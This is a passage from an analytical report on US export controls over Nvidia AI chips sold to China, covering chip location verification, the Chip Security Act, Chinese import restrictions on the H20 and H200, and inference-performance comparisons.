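A fast reply is strong evidence of a chip's location, provided that the chip identifies itself cryptographically so the server knows which chip replied. A slow reply is weak evidence because network congestion can delay a reply even from a nearby chip. A missing reply is grounds for an inspection but doesn't show where the chip is.

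The check also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent an accelerator in Malaysia, and the check will correctly show that it is in Malaysia. The US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres addresses that problem. For an H20 that a Chinese company had bought legally, a check would only confirm that the chip was in China, where Nvidia had sold it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Dylan Martin reported in CRN that the company aimed to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and assesses location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers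 to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

Nvidia gave no start date and did not say whether the requirement extends to chips that customers already own. It will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cautions that the tool is neither a GPS locator built into the GPU nor a remote shutdown system. Even so, the requirement makes Reber's distinction between optional software and imposed controls harder to maintain. Customers can still see the software, but a neocloud that wants to stay on good terms with Nvidia can no longer treat it as optional.

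### The Chip Security Act

Cotton's bill is called the Chip Security Act. Eight lawmakers from both parties, including Foster, introduced the House version on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). They wanted chipmakers to include technology for verifying a chip's location before exporting it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the idea appeals because BIS, with few staff and little money, has almost no chance of following every smuggled chip through the many companies and countries involved.

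The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site and location signals sent by the chip. The Commerce Department chooses which to require, so a chip could comply without reporting its location.

The committee also gave the department more time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical blog post that quotes the text at length, compares the two versions:

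| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Set up reporting of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

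On this timetable, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment, if at all. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving a dishonest customer time to prepare. This is a sensible criticism of the definition, but the passages Rehman quotes would not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in a report published on 12 November 2026, that when he raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as adding that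 "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

Foster is a sponsor of the bill and was describing a private conversation, so his account needs corroboration. Some came less than three weeks later, when Nvidia told its foreign neocloud customers to install software that estimates where their chips are. The company probably would not have done so if it thought the method unworkable. The association's objection is also weak against the committee's version, which requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. It is harder to say whether location signals would be reliable enough to catch a determined smuggler, and large-scale use would provide the first real evidence.

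By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). It was the first time he had signalled support for the measures, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on the package. If the committee's deadlines survive and the president signs the bill in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement.

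### Pressure on buyers and checks at the border

While American lawmakers debated how to keep chips out of China, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the ones Nvidia could sell there. The summons was one of several measures. Earlier, in December 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's antitrust regulator, had announced an investigation into Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. SAMR had approved the purchase in 2020 on conditions that included supplying the Chinese market on fair terms. US export controls later made it illegal for Nvidia to sell its best GPUs there without a licence.

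On 15 September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the antitrust law and the conditions of the approval. It did not explain how, and said it would investigate further. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, the White House said that China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies. It is unclear whether SAMR has formally closed its Nvidia investigation.

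Pressure on buyers of the H20 began in the summer of 2025. Demand had been strong. DW cites a Reuters report from the week of the summons that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC because its existing stock would not be enough. Bloomberg Government reported in *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) that by 12 August the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the chip. The notices discouraged it most strongly for government and national security work, where a real fear of backdoors would matter most.

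In September the CAC went further, telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, the Financial Times reported. Officials had compared Chinese processors with the Nvidia products that US rules allowed and concluded that the Chinese ones were as good or better. That conclusion gave them a reason to protect domestic chipmakers whether or not Nvidia's chips had a backdoor.

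In October the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to check chip shipments, at first to make sure that companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips. The checks later extended to all advanced chips, including smuggled models that US law barred from China. This helped enforce American export controls, whether or not the Chinese government intended it to.

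### H200 deliveries and the halt of November 2026

When Washington opened the way for H200 sales to China, Beijing restricted imports of the chip without banning it outright. In late January 2026 it cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner. On 14 July, however, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments under the US licences amounted to a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

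In August China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, deciding case by case. Kessler had already mentioned a few shipments in July, but his count included Hong Kong, so those chips may not have reached the mainland. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the August permits required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. James put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, higher than the 75,000 in the US licence records.

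The limit left the companies with few places to put the rest. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to chips bound for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, but US export rules treat it as part of China, so storing a chip there could comply with both governments' rules. That may be one reason so many chips ended up in the city. In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports, and that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

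These limits make more sense as industrial policy than as a precaution against a backdoor. Beijing let its leading AI developers have some H200s while preserving most of the demand for Chinese suppliers. The first companies to receive the chips were ByteDance and Tencent, which hold personal data on hundreds of millions of people. A regulator that believed an American company could secretly access the chips would have kept them away from such buyers.

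Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At a plausible H200 price of $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Spread over 600,000 chips, it would be only $4,000 each, and sales in earlier quarters had been negligible. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the reported number is too high.

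On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's resignation the week before, told investors: "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." Huang has since returned. The company's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. China's import limits are an obvious possible explanation, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips when others were already queued in Hong Kong, but the company has not confirmed this.

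## What the chips gave China and whether the United States should sell them

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek's training of its V3 model is the best-documented use of a China-specific chip. The company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

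Because V3 is divided into sub-networks, it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This reduces arithmetic but creates traffic between chips. Without changes, moving data between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers hid most of the delay by having each chip calculate on one batch of data while it exchanged another. They also sent each token to at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for communication. They saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a technique that splits single matrix multiplications across chips and needs very fast links between them.

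Most of this work dealt with the network between servers, which carried 50 GB/s per chip. NVLink, which connects the chips inside a server, was still about three times as fast, even after Nvidia's cut. For this model, then, the US limit slowed a link that was not the main bottleneck and did not reduce the chip's speed at AI arithmetic.

The run shows that a skilled team could train a leading model on chips that met the 2022 limit. It does not show how much the slower link hampered training, because DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s. It also does not show that limits on arithmetic speed would fail, since DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the cluster's peak 16-bit rate. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money, according to *The H20 Problem*, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank,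 published shortly before the April 2025 licence requirement.

### The H20 with one user and with many

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the H100 performs 989 trillion. Matching one H100 in training arithmetic therefore takes about 6.7 H20s, plus the extra servers and power to run them.

Generating text for a single user depends mainly on memory bandwidth instead, because the chip has to read all the model's weights for each token. The minimum time per token is the size of the weights divided by the memory bandwidth. A model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 60 GB:

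- H20: 60 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 15 milliseconds
- H100: 60 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 18 milliseconds

Real systems run slower than the ideal speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached only about a quarter of that speed on short texts, mainly because of delays in issuing instructions to the chip. Such delays should matter less for larger models, which spend longer on each read.

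When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the weights once per step and applies them to each user's next token. Adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading time, and the longer of the two determines how long the step takes. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 60 billion in this example, which takes 0.4 milliseconds on the H20 and 0.06 on the H100.

| Simultaneous users | H20: time per step (ms) | H100: time per step (ms) | H20: total tokens per second | H100: total tokens per second |
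|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 67 | 56 |
| 32 | 15 | 18 | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 41 | 18 | 2,500 | 5,600 |
| 300 | 122 | 18 | 2,500 | 16,500 |

Arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. The table ignores the intermediate results that the chip stores and rereads for each user. These grow as conversations get longer, which favours the H20 because its memory is faster than the H100's and holds more (96 GB against 80 GB).

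Measurements follow the same pattern. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese payments company Ant Group runs the DeepSeek-R1 model on H20s. A server with eight H20s processed 16,500 input tokens and generated 5,700 output tokens per second. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 for a server with eight H100s. The H100 server was three to four times as fast, though it probably benefited from test prompts that were half as long.

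With a single user, the gap is much smaller, even between the H20 and Nvidia's much newer B300. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), Ant Group engineers report 271 tokens per second from eight H20s of a later version with 141 GB of memory. The best reported figure for the B300 was 384, though it has about 46 times the peak arithmetic in the formats used. The H20's weakness returned with more users. In a larger H20 installation, increasing the load from one request per chip to 32 raised each chip's output only tenfold, so each user's speed fell from 77 tokens per second to 24.

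The H20 can also help with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them. The attempts are inference. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s, sets that cost about the same. The H20s finished mathematics problems, where the model writes long answers in a few turns, in 49 to 79 per cent of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, where the model must keep processing new input, the H800s needed as little as 53 per cent of the H20s' time. Software engineering tasks also involve many turns, so the growth of AI agents does not necessarily make the H20 more valuable.

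### H20 sales and Chinese chip output

IFP estimated in 2025 that China had about one million H20s and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more, worth over $16 billion. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's H20 purchases up to April 2025 at about 1.5 million, equal to 224,000 H100s in computing power for training. It estimates that all the foreign AI chips China had bought legally were equal to about 460,000 H100s, so H20s made up nearly half of the total. The H20 accounted for about 13 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip sales between February 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

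Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly from a low base. The market research firm IDC's figures, as Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) report them, show how the market has shifted:

| Shipments in China | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
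|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| All suppliers | about 4 million | about 2 million |

The total for 2026 is calculated from Nvidia's number and share. IDC counts cards of any power, and its Nvidia figures probably include many weaker models, since the company shipped very few H200s in those six months. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts only high-end accelerators. It forecasts 2.12 million from Chinese suppliers in 2026, up 136 per cent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's count of 1.65 million for Chinese suppliers that year.

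Huawei shipped far more AI chips in 2025 than most forecasts had predicted. In June of that year, the US Commerce Department said that all of China would make 200,000. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed a deliberately high 800,000 for Huawei alone, double the highest public estimate. That figure turned out to be about right. But McGuire calculated that even 800,000 of Huawei's best chips would provide only about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. Huawei's shipments may also overstate what Chinese factories can make, because TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

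### The case for selling

Nvidia and its supporters in government argue that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's takes time and money. Opponents of the sales concede much of this dependence. For example, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and says that Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

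Further sales may not preserve this dependence. Buyers will stay dependent only if they expect supplies to continue, and the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* finds Chinese commentators divided over the H200. Some want the fastest chips available so that China does not fall behind. Others cite the H20 as proof that the United States can withdraw access at any time, and they see buying American chips as a reason to develop Chinese ones faster.

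Another argument is that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Jensen Huang said in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and that the United States should protect its security while maximising exports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang had called conceding the market "a disservice to our country" that April.

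IFP replies that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so a Chinese order would take factory capacity from another customer and add little to revenue. This objection is strong while supply is short, but it would weaken if demand elsewhere fell, and it does not apply to finished H20s that no other customer wants.

White House adviser David Sacks warned that refusing to sell would give Huawei the Chinese market. According to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, was reportedly a major factor in the White House's decision on the H200. Every Nvidia sale could deny Huawei revenue and the experience of supporting large customers.

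Nvidia's sales take revenue from Huawei only if Huawei would otherwise have made those sales. McGuire and IFP argue that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so Nvidia's chips add to China's supply and displace few of Huawei's. McGuire expected Huawei to build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, even on aggressive assumptions, compared with almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia systems. Chipmaking equipment and memory are the main limits on Huawei's production, and Nvidia's sales affect neither. The case for selling is stronger over a longer period, because revenue lost today could reduce Huawei's investment in future chips, although Chinese state support makes that effect smaller.

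### The case against selling

John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, and several former national security officials opposed H20 sales and the later H200 decision. Analysts who share their view base their argument on China's shortage of computing power. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, leaving chips as the one large American advantage.

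IFP estimated how much of that advantage sales would remove. It compared the AI computing power from chips made in 2026 that each country would obtain, under several assumptions about Chinese demand. The results depend on whether American companies use the 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the H200 lacks:

| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic |
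|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.3 to 4.0 | 2.1 to 6.7 |

These figures are useful as outer limits. The top row leaves out smuggling, which certainly occurs, and the bottom row assumes no limit on quantity, although the government imposed one. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports that the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents. The government had approved almost that number by May.

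McGuire calculated that three million H200s would be about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. By the same measure, the approved chips, counting AMD's as H200s, would be about 2.6 per cent, and Huawei's entire output that year would be about 4 per cent, even on his aggressive assumption. The approved sales would have left the United States with a large lead, but they would have given China the equivalent of well over half a year of Huawei's production. They also exceed all the foreign computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China had legally bought before.

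Opponents also argue that inference now drives capability. IFP points out that developers use it to generate training data, run reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. It therefore concluded that the H20, which it rated 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, was a serious gap in the controls. The premise is sound, and the experiments by Gao and colleagues support it for long answers. But the H100 results show that the 20 per cent advantage disappears when a chip serves many users, which is how large companies usually run their chips to save money.

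The last argument is that China will replace American chips whatever the United States does. IFP expected the Chinese government to create demand for domestic chips through purchasing rules and import restrictions, and to keep subsidising chipmakers. If so, sales would give China computing power in the meantime and the United States little lasting influence.

### Events since the H200 approval

China's import limits have prevented a full test of either side's predictions, but they fit IFP's expectation that the government would protect demand for domestic chips. They fit less well with McGuire's view that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, because China also restricted the much better chip that the United States then offered. China may still be holding out for Blackwell, but a real preference for domestic suppliers now looks like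 the simpler explanation.

Licensed sales have not produced the feared surge in Chinese computing power. US limits explain little of this, since BIS approved far more chips than reached the mainland. The risk remains, because if the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and China lets them in, they would add more computing power for training than all its earlier legal purchases combined.

Huawei's share of the market rose from 20 to 28 per cent as Nvidia's fell. This fits the warning from Nvidia's supporters, but the cause is uncertain because both governments were restricting Nvidia at the time. Total shipments stayed at about the 2025 rate, so Chinese suppliers were replacing Nvidia's lost sales without yet expanding the market, as one would expect if their production were the constraint. Huang has acknowledged that Chinese competitors have become "giants". More Nvidia sales in 2025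 might have slowed them, but Chinese officials began discouraging H20 purchases within weeks of the US reversal that July.

### Why the H20 and the H200 need separate answers

Critics of Lutnick's "fourth-best" defence reply that a chip can be well behind the best American chips and still be better than anything China makes, as AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* explains. This argument applies much better to the H200 than to the H20.

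Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, about five times the H20's, though its memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s is a fifth lower. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* concludes that Chinese chips can match the H20, and Huawei claims nearly three times the H20's performance for its newer Atlas 350. Selling H20s therefore gives Chinese companies more inference capacity but, apart from the quantity, little they could not get at home. It is also more likely to take an order away from Huawei. The case for selling existing stock is reasonable, but making new H20s is harder to justify because each one uses silicon that could have gone into a far stronger H100.

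The H200 has 32 per cent more TPP than the 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, and Huawei's published plans include no chip that matches it before the last quarter of 2027. IFP estimated that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 per cent more. Nvidia's supporters would have to show that selling H200s to China would slow Huawei enough to outweigh this gain, and the evidence on Huawei's production makes that unlikely for the next year or two.
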